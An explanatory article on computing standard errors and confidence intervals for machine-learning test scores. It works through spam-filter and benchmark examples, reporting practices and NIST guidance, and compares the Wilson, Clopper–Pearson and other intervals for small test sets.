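# Standard errors and confidence intervals for performance measured on a finite test set

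## What does a test score estimate?

Developers usually measure a finished machine-learning model on a test set, which is a set of examples they kept out of training and tuning. A spam filter, for example, is a classifier, meaning a model that assigns each case to a category, here "spam" or "not spam". If its developers run it on 1,000 test emails whose correct labels they know, and it gets 870 right, they report an accuracy of 87%.

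The filter's accuracy on the 1,000 test emails is exactly 87%. The developers want to know how accurate it will be on emails outside the test set, and 87% is only an estimate of that. On another 1,000 emails from the same source, the same filter might have classified 858 correctly, or 881.

To say what 87% is an estimate of, some vocabulary helps. A per-example score is the number a model earns on one test example. For accuracy it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can also be a loss, which is a penalty that grows with the size of the error, or a utility, which puts a value on the outcome: a filter might lose one point for letting spam through and twenty for deleting a genuine message. If s₁ is the score on the first example, s₂ the score on the next, and so on up to sₙ, the test score is their mean:

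s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

For the filter, that is 870 ones and 130 zeros divided by 1,000, or 0.87.

The population is all the cases that the test set was drawn from. True performance, μ, is the mean score that the fitted model would have over the whole population. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, a set of machine-learning course notes, describes the same idea using loss. The average loss on the test set estimates the "generalization error", which is the average loss on an infinite test set with the same distribution. If the test cases are drawn at random from the population, the mean test score is an unbiased estimate of μ. The mean from any one test set may be above or below μ, but the average of these means over all possible test sets is μ.

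A spam filter can be tested on a sample from a real stream of email. The population is harder to picture for benchmarks, the question sets that researchers use to test language models, because nobody has a list of, say, all possible mathematics problems from which to draw 5,000 at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, therefore treats the questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. The mean score over that super-population represents the underlying skill that the benchmark is meant to measure. This assumption is the usual starting point, but an error bar on a benchmark score has a clear meaning only to the extent that the assumption is reasonable. The paper introducing *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing language-model tests, describes any evaluation result as "a noisy estimate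 of an underlying population quantity, not the quantity itself".

### One fixed model, many possible test sets

All of this treats the model as fixed and the test set as random, even though the developers have exactly one of each. The model is treated as fixed because whoever installs the filter wants to know how well this particular one works, with the parameters that training happened to give it. Its true performance is a fixed but unknown number. The randomness comes from which 1,000 emails ended up in the test set.

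Training the filter again on other data would produce a different model with its own true performance. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, a standard error on a test score concerns the future performance of one fitted model and gives no information about whether the method would work as well after retraining.

We can treat the model as fixed only because the test emails played no part in making it. If the developers had tried fifty versions of the filter on the same 1,000 emails and kept the one with the highest score, part of its 870 would probably be due to chance: it happened to do well on those particular emails. Scores selected this way are on average higher than the filters' true performance, and a larger error bar would not remove that bias.

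With the model fixed, two kinds of spread are easy to confuse because their names are similar. The standard deviation is the spread of individual scores around their mean. The filter's scores are all ones and zeros, and their standard deviation is about 0.34. That figure would stay roughly the same in a test on 100,000 emails, because each email would still score either 1 or 0.

The standard error is the standard deviation that the mean score would show across repeated test sets. It equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of examples. For 870 correct out of 1,000 emails, it is about 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. Unlike the standard deviation of the scores, the standard error shrinks as the test set grows. With 100,000 emails and the same accuracy, it would be about 0.1 percentage points.

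Miller uses two invented models on real benchmarks to show how large the practical difference is. Their scores have standard errors of 0.7 percentage points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and around 3 points on HumanEval, a set of only 164 Python programming problems. A three-point lead that would be meaningful on MATH could therefore easily be noise on HumanEval. Miller recommends that every table of results give the number of questions, and the standard error in parentheses beside or beneath each score. The filter's entry would read 87.0% (1.1%), with n = 1,000.

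### What the 95% refers to

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for the filter gives a range of 84.9% to 89.1%.

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes how often the method would produce an interval containing the true value if the test were repeated many times. Suppose the filter's true performance, which nobody knows, is 88%, and a hundred teams each run it on their own sample of 1,000 fresh emails. About two thirds of the teams find that the filter gets between 870 and 890 emails right, and about 95 of them find a number between 860 and 900. Each team then computes an interval from its own data using the same method. A team with 870 right gets 84.9% to 89.1%, which contains 88%, while a team with 850 right gets 82.8% to 87.2%, which doesn't. About 95 of the hundred intervals contain the true value, but no team can tell from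 its own data whether its interval is one of them.

The coverage of a rule for computing intervals is the proportion of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. The 95% is the rule's coverage, not the probability that true performance lies between 84.9% and 89.1%, although most people read it that way.

Suppose the developers then run the filter on 100,000 more emails from the same source, and it gets 89.4% of them right. With a test set that large, true performance is almost certainly above 89.1%, so the interval from the first 1,000 emails very probably missed it. It would be strange to keep giving that interval a 95% chance of containing the true performance, even though the method that produced it was sound and its coverage has not changed.

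To attach a probability to one particular range, an analyst has to start from an assumption about which values of true performance were plausible before the test. Bayesian statistics calls this assumption a prior and uses it to produce a "credible interval". Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, acknowledges the distinction between credible and confidence intervals in a footnote but calls it pedantic and largely irrelevant to practical decisions, partly because the two typically converge for large datasets. That is fair for the filter. A prior that treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible gives a credible interval of about 84.8% to 88.9%, which is too close to the confidence interval to change any sensible decision. The distinction matters more when the test set is small, or when people already know a good deal about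 the model, as with the 100,000 emails.

The share of 95% intervals that contain the true accuracy can also differ from 95%. The 1.96 comes from a normal approximation that works well with 1,000 examples and 870 successes, but much less well with 20 examples or with a model that gets nearly everything right.

### Error bars without labels

Charts usually show uncertainty as error bars, thin lines that extend above and below each score. The trouble is that there is no single convention for their length. The filter's one result of 87% could appear with any of these:

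| Bar drawn around 87% | Range | Coverage of true performance |
|---|---|---|
| ± 1 standard deviation of the scores | 53% to 121% | not an interval for the mean |
| ± 1 standard error | 85.9% to 88.1% | about 68% |
| ± 1.96 standard errors | 84.9% to 89.1% | about 95% |

Readers can recognize the standard-deviation bar because it extends past 100%. Confusing the standard-error bar with the 95% interval is more harmful because the two look the same. A bar of one standard error on each side is about half as long as a 95% interval, and across repeated samples it misses the true value roughly one time in three instead of one time in twenty.

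Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argues that readers treat these short bars as close to certain. The opening example is a chart of several AI models on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner, because its bar touches none of the others. The bars are one standard error each way. Stretched to 95% intervals, they plainly overlap. (Overlap is a crude way to compare two models in any case, but it is what people look for in a chart.)

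In an informal survey of current practice, Arawjo found that Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus standard errors. Scale AI, a company that publishes model rankings, gives its scores plus or minus a figure labelled only as a "range" on the full leaderboard. Anthropic described some recent bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which identifies the resampling method but not whether the bars show a standard error or an interval, or the interval's level. Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Many results have no measure of uncertainty. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test.

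Conferences have tried to fix this by asking for disclosure. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, has authors complete a checklist. *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) traces its present wording on error bars to 2024, and *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints the guidelines. Under these guidelines, authors should state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Bars of one standard error are acceptable if they are labeled as such. Authors should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

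Arawjo would go further and make 95% intervals the default for charts, while still reporting standard errors. That seems right, because people judge a chart by eye before they read the caption, and may not read it at all. In a table, where Miller wants standard errors, readers have to do some arithmetic anyway, and a labelled standard error loses no information because they can double it to get the approximate margin of a 95% interval.

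### The NIST draft

Test scores now inform decisions about which AI systems to buy and deploy, and official guidance has begun to treat them as estimates. On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the draft as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices for the technical staff who run such tests, and invited comments until March 31. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, and not treat benchmark scores as absolute measures. Because the draft accepts either one, readers of a report that follows it will still have to check whether the report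 gives confidence intervals or standard errors.

There was no sign of a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from ten members including the United States, published *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on AI 800-2. Its links to AI 800-2 still lead to the January draft. On November 24, NIST announced *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opens a separate draft for comment and does not replace AI 800-2.

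According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's section on statistics names two sources of variation that add together. One is chance in the model's answers, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The other is the hypothetical sampling of test questions from a super-population. An evaluator who cares only about the questions in hand can leave out this second source. Another NIST report, AI 800-3, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy" over all similar questions. The spam filter always gives the same email the same label, so its standard error of 1.1 points comes entirely from the choice of emails.

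## Why does the spread of scores give a standard error?

Developers normally have only one test set, but they can use it to estimate how much the mean score would vary across many test sets. That variation depends on how much individual scores vary and how many scores are averaged, and a single test set contains information about both.

### From one score to the mean of many

Suppose the spam filter's developers draw one email at random from the population. Its score has mean μ, the filter's true performance. The variance of the score, σ², is its average squared distance from μ, and the standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance.

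Now add the scores of two emails. The sum has mean 2μ, and its squared distance from that mean is

(s₁ − μ)² + (s₂ − μ)² + 2(s₁ − μ)(s₂ − μ)

The first two terms are each σ² on average. The last term averages zero if the emails are independent, because the second score is μ on average whatever the first score is. So the variance of the sum is 2σ². By the same argument, the sum of n independent scores has variance nσ².

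The mean is that sum divided by n. Variance is in squared units, so dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n²:

Var(s̄) = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

The variance of the mean score is σ²/n, and the standard error is its square root, σ/√n. It shrinks as n grows because high and low scores partly cancel. The typical deviation of the sum grows only in proportion to √n, and the mean is the sum divided by n, so the typical deviation of the mean is proportional to 1/√n.

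### Estimating σ from the sample

The developers don't know σ, which is a property of the whole population, so they have to estimate it from the scores they have. The obvious estimate is the average squared distance between those scores and their own mean, s̄. This comes out slightly too small, because s̄ is the point that minimizes the total squared distance to the scores in the sample, and μ is nearly always somewhere else. The exact relation is

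Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² = Σ(sᵢ − μ)² − n(s̄ − μ)²

On average, the right-hand side is nσ² − n(σ²/n), or (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n − 1 instead of n therefore gives an estimate of the variance that is correct on average:

σ̂² = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)

With 1,000 emails, the choice between n and n − 1 changes the standard error by about one part in 2,000. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, this is a small detail, and anyone whose sample is small enough for it to matter needs more careful statistics anyway.

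### From the standard error to the interval

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, the distribution of their mean approaches a normal distribution as n grows, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. The filter's scores are all 0 or 1, but the number of correct answers in 1,000 emails still closely follows a normal distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center, so the mean falls within 1.96σ/√n of μ in about 95% of test sets.

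This still involves the unknown σ. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, fill the gap with Slutsky's theorem. As n grows, the estimate σ̂ settles down to σ, and the theorem implies that swapping one for the other leaves the limiting normal distribution unchanged. So the ratio

(s̄ − μ) / (σ̂/√n)

lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of large test sets. If s̄ is within a certain distance of μ, then μ is within the same distance of s̄, which gives the normal interval:

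s̄ ± 1.96 × σ̂/√n

Both theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, so neither guarantees anything about a test set of 20 or even 1,000 items. The approximation is also less accurate far from the center. The Edinburgh notes caution against trusting it several standard deviations from the mean, so a 95% interval is more reliable than a 99.99% interval from the same data.

### Right-or-wrong scores

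For scores of 0 and 1, the variance depends only on the accuracy. Write p for the true accuracy. Squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so the average squared score is also p. The variance of any quantity is its average square minus the square of its average, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). Putting the observed accuracy p̂ in place of p gives

standard error = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The filter got 870 of 1,000 emails right, so the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.87 × 0.13/1,000) = 0.0106, or 1.06 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.08 points, and hence the interval of 84.9% to 89.1%.

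Since p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, the standard error cannot exceed 0.5/√n. This limit is known before the test is run. With 1,000 examples, the margin of a 95% interval will be at most about 3.1 percentage points.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, apply the same formula to other proportions, such as sensitivity. The filter's sensitivity is the share of spam that it catches. For each proportion, n is the number of examples that count toward it. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 test emails are spam and the filter catches 280 of them. Its sensitivity is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 points. That is more than twice the standard error of the accuracy, mainly because n is 400 instead of 1,000.

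### The price of precision

Because the standard error depends on the square root of n, halving the width of an interval takes four times as much data. The filter's developers would need about 4,000 emails to cut their margin from 2.1 points to 1.0.

Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1 as a general target for measures that run from 0 to 1. For a filter with 87% accuracy, that requires 174 emails. An interval half as wide requires 696, and one a tenth as wide requires over 17,000.

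The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. As long as the test set is a small fraction of the population, 1,000 emails give the same precision whether they come from a stream of ten million or ten billion.

Quadrupling the test set can be very expensive for specialist benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that law students annotated and attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. At the same price per contract, a version with intervals half as wide would cost about $8 million.

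### Losses and utilities

The general formula, σ̂/√n, applies to any mean of per-example scores, including losses and utilities. Suppose the filter's 130 errors were 120 spam messages that it let through, with a loss of one point each, and 10 genuine messages that it deleted, with a loss of twenty points each. The total loss is 320 points, or 0.32 per email. The standard deviation of the per-email losses is 2.0, so the standard error is 0.063 and the 95% interval is about 0.20 to 0.44.

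The mean cost is much less precise than the accuracy, although both come from the same 1,000 emails. Nearly all the spread in the costs comes from the ten deleted messages. If another test set happened to contain five or fifteen such deletions, the mean cost would be 0.22 or 0.42, respectively.

Medical researchers use a utility of this type called net benefit, which measures whether acting on a model's predictions does more good than harm. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) defines it using a threshold probability t, the lowest predicted risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. Someone who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but no lower, is in effect willing to have four unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. Net benefit therefore subtracts a quarter of a true positive's value for each false positive. In general, the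 weight on a false positive is the odds at the threshold, t/(1 − t).

At a fixed threshold of 0.2, each patient thus has a score of 1 for a true positive, −0.25 for a false positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model evaluated on 1,000 patients produces 80 true positives and 120 false positives:

- The mean score, or net benefit, is (80 − 0.25 × 120)/1,000 = 0.050.
- The average squared score is (80 + 0.0625 × 120)/1,000 = 0.0875.
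- The variance is 0.0875 − 0.050² = 0.085, so the standard deviation is 0.292.
- The standard error is 0.292/√1,000 = 0.0092.

The 95% interval is about 0.032 to 0.068. A net benefit of 0.050 is worth as much as finding five cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies.

The threshold must be chosen without using the test data. If analysts try many thresholds and report the one with the highest net benefit, the result is biased upward. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* proposed a bootstrap for these confidence intervals, which repeatedly resamples the patients and refits the model. The ordinary standard error formula is enough for a finished model at a fixed threshold.

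Vickers and colleagues doubt that anyone should base a decision on such an interval. In their hypothetical study of 600 men, a model for predicting high-grade prostate cancer has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a threshold of 10%, against 0.1574 for giving every man a biopsy. The difference is equivalent to sparing nine men in every 100 a biopsy without missing any more cancers. But the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, with a lower limit of −0.0004, and the study would have to be four or five times larger to have a reasonable chance of excluding zero.

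They would use the model anyway. A doctor who sees a patient the next day has to choose one policy or the other, and waiting for statistical significance means continuing with the policy that looks worse. They think uncertainty should instead guide whether to do more research, for example if the lower end of the interval showed a clear possibility of harm.

That argument is convincing when the utility includes everything that matters. It is weaker when the utility leaves out the cost of switching, or when the study doesn't account for one option's long record of use. In either case, the standard error is still worth computing because it shows how easily the ranking could change with another sample.

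### Fractional scores and the Llama 3 report

The shortcut √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) is correct only when each question is scored 0 or 1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 language models, was unusual at the time in giving 95% intervals for many benchmark scores, and it used this shortcut for all of them. The shortcut is appropriate for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and a score of 37.2% has a margin of 7.4 points.

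But some benchmarks give partial credit. Reading-comprehension tests often use an F1 score, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer and can be any number from 0 to 1. Miller pointed out that the shortcut makes the intervals for such scores too wide.

The reason is that squaring a number strictly between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. For 0/1 scores, the average square equals the mean. For fractional scores, it is lower, and so is the variance:

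variance = s̄(1 − s̄) − average of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

The shortcut leaves out the last term, which is zero only if every score is 0 or 1. Suppose half of 1,000 answers score 0.6 and the other half score 1. The mean is 0.8, so the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.0126. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the correct standard error is 0.0063, half as large. If every answer scored exactly 0.8, the correct standard error would be zero, but the shortcut would still give 0.0126.

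The Llama 3 report acknowledged that its intervals were approximate. It described preliminary bootstrap experiments that supported the method, but only for discrete metrics, and it omitted intervals for scores that are not simple averages. An average of F1 scores fits neither case, because it is a simple average of scores that can take values between 0 and 1.

Intervals that are too wide are a fairly harmless error, because they make a result look less certain than it is. Miller also thinks some of the report's reading-comprehension intervals are too narrow, because those tests ask several related questions about each passage. Software can easily avoid the problem with fractional scores by always dividing the standard deviation of the per-example scores by √n, which gives practically the same answer as the shortcut when the scores are all 0 or 1. According to Miller, Inspect, an open-source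 framework for testing language models, already does this.

### What has to be true of the test cases

The derivation uses only the scores, so it places conditions on the test cases and their scores but not on how the developers built the model. The filter could be a neural network, a list of hand-written rules or a person reading each message. Whittle and colleagues make the same point about medical models built with machine learning, which researchers can evaluate from their outputs even if no one could write down an equation for the model.

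The spread of scores gives a valid standard error only if the test cases were not used to train or tune the model. A model that has memorized the answers to 1,000 test questions will get all of them right and have a standard error of zero, however badly it does on new questions.

The draws must also be independent, because the derivation dropped the term 2(s₁ − μ)(s₂ − μ) by assuming it averages zero. If the test emails were 100 different messages with ten copies of each, the true standard error would be about 3.4 points instead of 1.06. Groups of related questions cause a milder version of the same problem.

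Sampling cases independently doesn't help if they come from the wrong population. A confidence interval computed from a company's office email applies to that email and may be far off for messages to a school. Even a random sample of today's messages represents next year's only if the mix of email stays similar, and spammers have a strong incentive to change it.

The relevant population depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that the standard deviation divided by √n gives valid intervals for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same intervals are too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself, because they include variation from sampling questions, and the benchmark's questions are fixed.

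Scores with fixed upper and lower limits, such as accuracy, always have finite variance, but losses without a limit may not. For example, if a model predicts house prices and its loss is the squared error, very large errors can be common enough that the loss has a finite mean but an infinite variance. There is then no finite σ to estimate. As the test set grows, occasional huge errors keep pushing up the sample standard deviation, and the sample mean converges more slowly than the formula implies.

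### Rare, large losses

Even when the variance is finite, the normal approximation works only if n is large enough, and for some utilities 1,000 cases is far too few. Suppose an automated system loses 500 points on one case in 1,000 and earns 1 point on each of the rest. Its true mean utility is 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.5 points per case.

In a random sample of 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing no loss is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. Every score in such a sample is 1, so the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0, and the formula gives a standard error of 0. The mean appears exact but is twice the true value.

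| Losses in 1,000 cases | Share of samples | Mean utility | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.48 to 1.48 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.00 | 0.71 | −1.39 to 1.39 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.50 | 0.87 | −2.20 to 1.20 |

Across all possible samples, only about 63% of these "95%" intervals contain the true mean. Almost all the misses are in the same direction, because the samples that make the system look best also have the smallest standard errors. Anyone choosing among several systems by their test results would tend to pick one whose losses didn't appear in the test.

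Ordinary accuracy can also produce an interval of zero width. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists two of its models at 100.0 ± 0.0 on an Advanced Placement biology exam, but those models could still get other biology questions wrong. Other interval formulas work better for small tests and perfect scores.

A rule of thumb from the statistician William Cochran gives some idea of how many cases are enough. As Kott and Levine (2024), in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, state it, the normal interval is reasonable when n is greater than 25 times the square of the population's skewness. Skewness is a measure of how lopsided a distribution is: the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by σ³. The sign makes no difference here, because the rule squares it. Using the observed scores to estimate the skewness in the first three examples, and the known loss rate in the last, gives:

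| Score | Cases needed under Cochran's rule | Cases tested |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's accuracy | about 120 | 1,000 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 0.2 | about 170 | 1,000 |
| Filter's cost per email | about 2,200 | 1,000 |
| Utility with a rare loss of 500 | about 25,000 | 1,000 |

So the 1,000 emails are plenty for the filter's accuracy but too few for a reliable interval on its cost. Cochran's rule is crude, but it fits reasonably well with simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. They drew true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100% and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Under the rule, 100 questions are enough only for accuracies between about 15% and 85%.

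The rule is hard to apply to rare losses because the analyst has to know the skewness, which can't be estimated reliably from a sample in which the loss never occurred. The analyst has to judge it from knowledge of the system, specifically how large the worst loss would be and roughly how often the conditions for it arise. If developers know that frequency, they can test many such cases separately and weight the results by it, instead of waiting for the cases to turn up in a random sample.

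## Which interval works for small test sets and extreme scores?

The normal interval for an accuracy fails visibly when a test set is small and a model scores very high on it. Bowyer and colleagues computed normal intervals for the published results on a LangChain tool-use benchmark with only 20 questions. Some intervals had zero width, and others extended past 100%.

If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the 95% normal-approximation interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 19 right, the interval is 85.4% to 104.6%, and every score from 17 to 19 gives an upper limit above 100%.

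Cutting the interval off at 100% hides the second fault but does not improve coverage. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 20 questions right 36% of the time, and the interval misses the true value every time that happens, so its coverage is 64%.

### Lucky and unlucky sample sizes

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed the coverage of the normal interval exactly. For a given true accuracy and number of examples, they added up the probabilities of all the scores whose intervals would contain the true accuracy. Statisticians already knew that coverage was poor near 0% and 100%. The surprise was how erratic it was everywhere else:

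| True proportion | Examples | Coverage of the 95% normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 95.1% |
| 50% | 40 | 91.9% |
| 10.6% | 100 | 95.2% |
| 10.7% | 100 | 91.1% |
| 0.5% | 591 | 94.5% |
| 0.5% | 592 | 79.2% |

The last two rows show where the jumps come from. A model that is right 99.5% of the time has a true error rate of 0.5%. If it makes exactly one error in n examples, the upper end of the interval for its error rate is about 2.96/n. That is just above 0.5% with 591 examples, so the interval contains the true rate, but just below 0.5% with 592, so the interval misses it. The probability of exactly one error is about 15%, so the extra example lowers the coverage by about 15 points.

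Cochran's rule doesn't detect this problem because it is based only on skewness. At a true accuracy of 50% the skewness is zero, so any sample size satisfies the rule, yet 40 examples give a coverage of 91.9%. According to Brown and colleagues, most of the error in a two-sided interval arises because the number of right answers is a whole number, and skewness is secondary.

They also checked the conditions that 11 popular textbooks attach to the normal interval. One common condition is at least five expected successes and five expected failures. Even in very large samples that meet it, coverage can be as low as 87.0%. Raising both minimums to ten only improves this to 90.5%. Normal intervals at higher confidence levels do even worse. With 20 examples, a 99% interval has an average coverage of 88.3%, and with 45 or fewer, its coverage never reaches 99%, whatever the true accuracy.

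### The Wilson interval

The normal interval estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy, which is why it vanishes after a perfect score. In 1927, the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed working from the true accuracy instead. Nobody knows the true accuracy, but an analyst can try every possible value. For each candidate p, the standard error would be √(p(1 − p)/n) if p were correct. The analyst keeps p if the observed accuracy is within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, the condition is

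|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Statisticians call this comparison the score test, and collecting all the values that pass it is known as inverting the test. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives a quadratic in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0

The values that satisfy it lie between the two roots, which are the limits of the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

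After a perfect score, the interval runs from n/(n + z²) to 1. For 20 right out of 20, that is 20/23.84 to 1, or 83.9% to 100%. The limits always lie between 0% and 100%.

The middle of the Wilson interval is (np̂ + z²/2)/(n + z²). Since z² is about 4, this is almost the accuracy the model would have had with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The adjustment pulls extreme scores toward 50% and matters less as n grows. For the spam filter's 870 out of 1,000, the Wilson interval is 84.8% to 88.9%, compared with 84.9% to 89.1% for the normal interval.

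### Four alternatives

In 1998, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull simplified Wilson's adjustment enough to teach it in a first statistics course. Their method adds two right and two wrong answers, then computes the normal interval. A score of 20 out of 20 becomes 22 out of 24, which gives an interval of 80.6% to 102.7%. The upper limit can still exceed 100%, but the interval no longer has zero width when every answer is right.

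The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a score at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% probability. Its upper limit is the accuracy at which a score at least as low has that probability. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit solves p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83.2%, and the upper limit is 100%. The interval's coverage is never below 95%.

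A Bayesian credible interval depends on the choice of prior. If the prior is uniform, so that every accuracy is equally plausible, the updated distribution after k right answers out of n is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The 95% credible interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. After 20 out of 20, the probability that the accuracy is below x is x²¹. This equals 0.025 at x = 83.9% and 0.975 at x = 99.9%, so the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

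The Jeffreys prior is also a beta distribution, with both parameters equal to one half, and it gives more weight to accuracies near 0% and 100%. For a perfect score, Brown and colleagues set the upper limit of the Jeffreys interval to 100%. With 20 questions, the lower limit is then 88.3%.

The table compares all six intervals. The last column gives the exact coverage on a 20-question test for a model with a true accuracy of 95%.

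| Interval | 20 out of 20 | 19 out of 20 | Coverage if true accuracy is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% to 100% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 63.9% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 92.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | 80.6% to 102.7% | 74.3% to 100.7% | 98.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Bayes, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Bayes, Jeffreys prior | 88.3% to 100% | 78.9% to 99.5% | 98.4% |

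None of the methods has exactly 95% coverage, and here none could, because a 20-question test has only 21 possible scores. A method's interval for a score of 17 either contains the true accuracy of 95% or doesn't, and the probability of scoring 17 is the difference between 92.5% and 98.4% coverage. Better methods make these jumps in coverage smaller but can't remove them.

The Jeffreys interval does well in this example, but its coverage drops to about 90% at a nearby true accuracy of 88%. Perfect scores then occur about 8% of the time, and the interval for a perfect score starts just above 88%. Brown and colleagues describe a modified version that uses the Clopper–Pearson limit for perfect scores.

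"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 or fewer examples. For larger samples, those two and the Agresti–Coull interval are so similar that the paper recommends Agresti–Coull because it is the simplest. It advises against the normal interval at any sample size.

Later simulations of AI tests mostly gave similar results. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated test sets of 10 to 250 examples with true proportions from 50% to 95%. With high proportions and fewer than 50 examples, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals were all reasonable, and Anglin preferred Agresti–Coull for its simplicity. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics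 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 examples. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

Both also warn against the ordinary bootstrap in small samples. It resamples the observed scores, so after a perfect score every resample contains only ones, and its interval has zero width too.

The Wilson interval is a good default for right-or-wrong scores. It needs no special software, stays within the possible range, and nearly matches the normal interval when the test set is large.

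### At least 95%, or about 95%?

Brown and colleagues called the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", but several statisticians who commented on the paper disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little. They pointed to refined exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper–Pearson but whose coverage never falls below 95%. With 25 examples, these were at most about 2.5 percentage points wider than the Jeffreys interval.

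Brown and colleagues replied that the exact intervals could be 8% to 10% longer than the alternatives, which is a real loss of precision. They also thought that guaranteeing "at least 95%" coverage didn't fit modern practice, since most statistical models are only approximately true.

That reply is convincing for an ordinary benchmark score. The questions are rarely a true random sample, so a guarantee that assumes random sampling doesn't justify much extra width. The reply is less convincing when someone uses a test to certify that a failure is rare, because too little coverage then leads people to declare systems safe too often.

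### When a test finds no failures

Suppose testers run a model on 300 randomly chosen requests and see no harmful responses. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on early clinical trials, derives an exact upper limit for this case. If the true rate is u, the probability of n trials with no failures is (1 − u)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

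(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so

u ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% error probability on one side. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n, or 1.2%.

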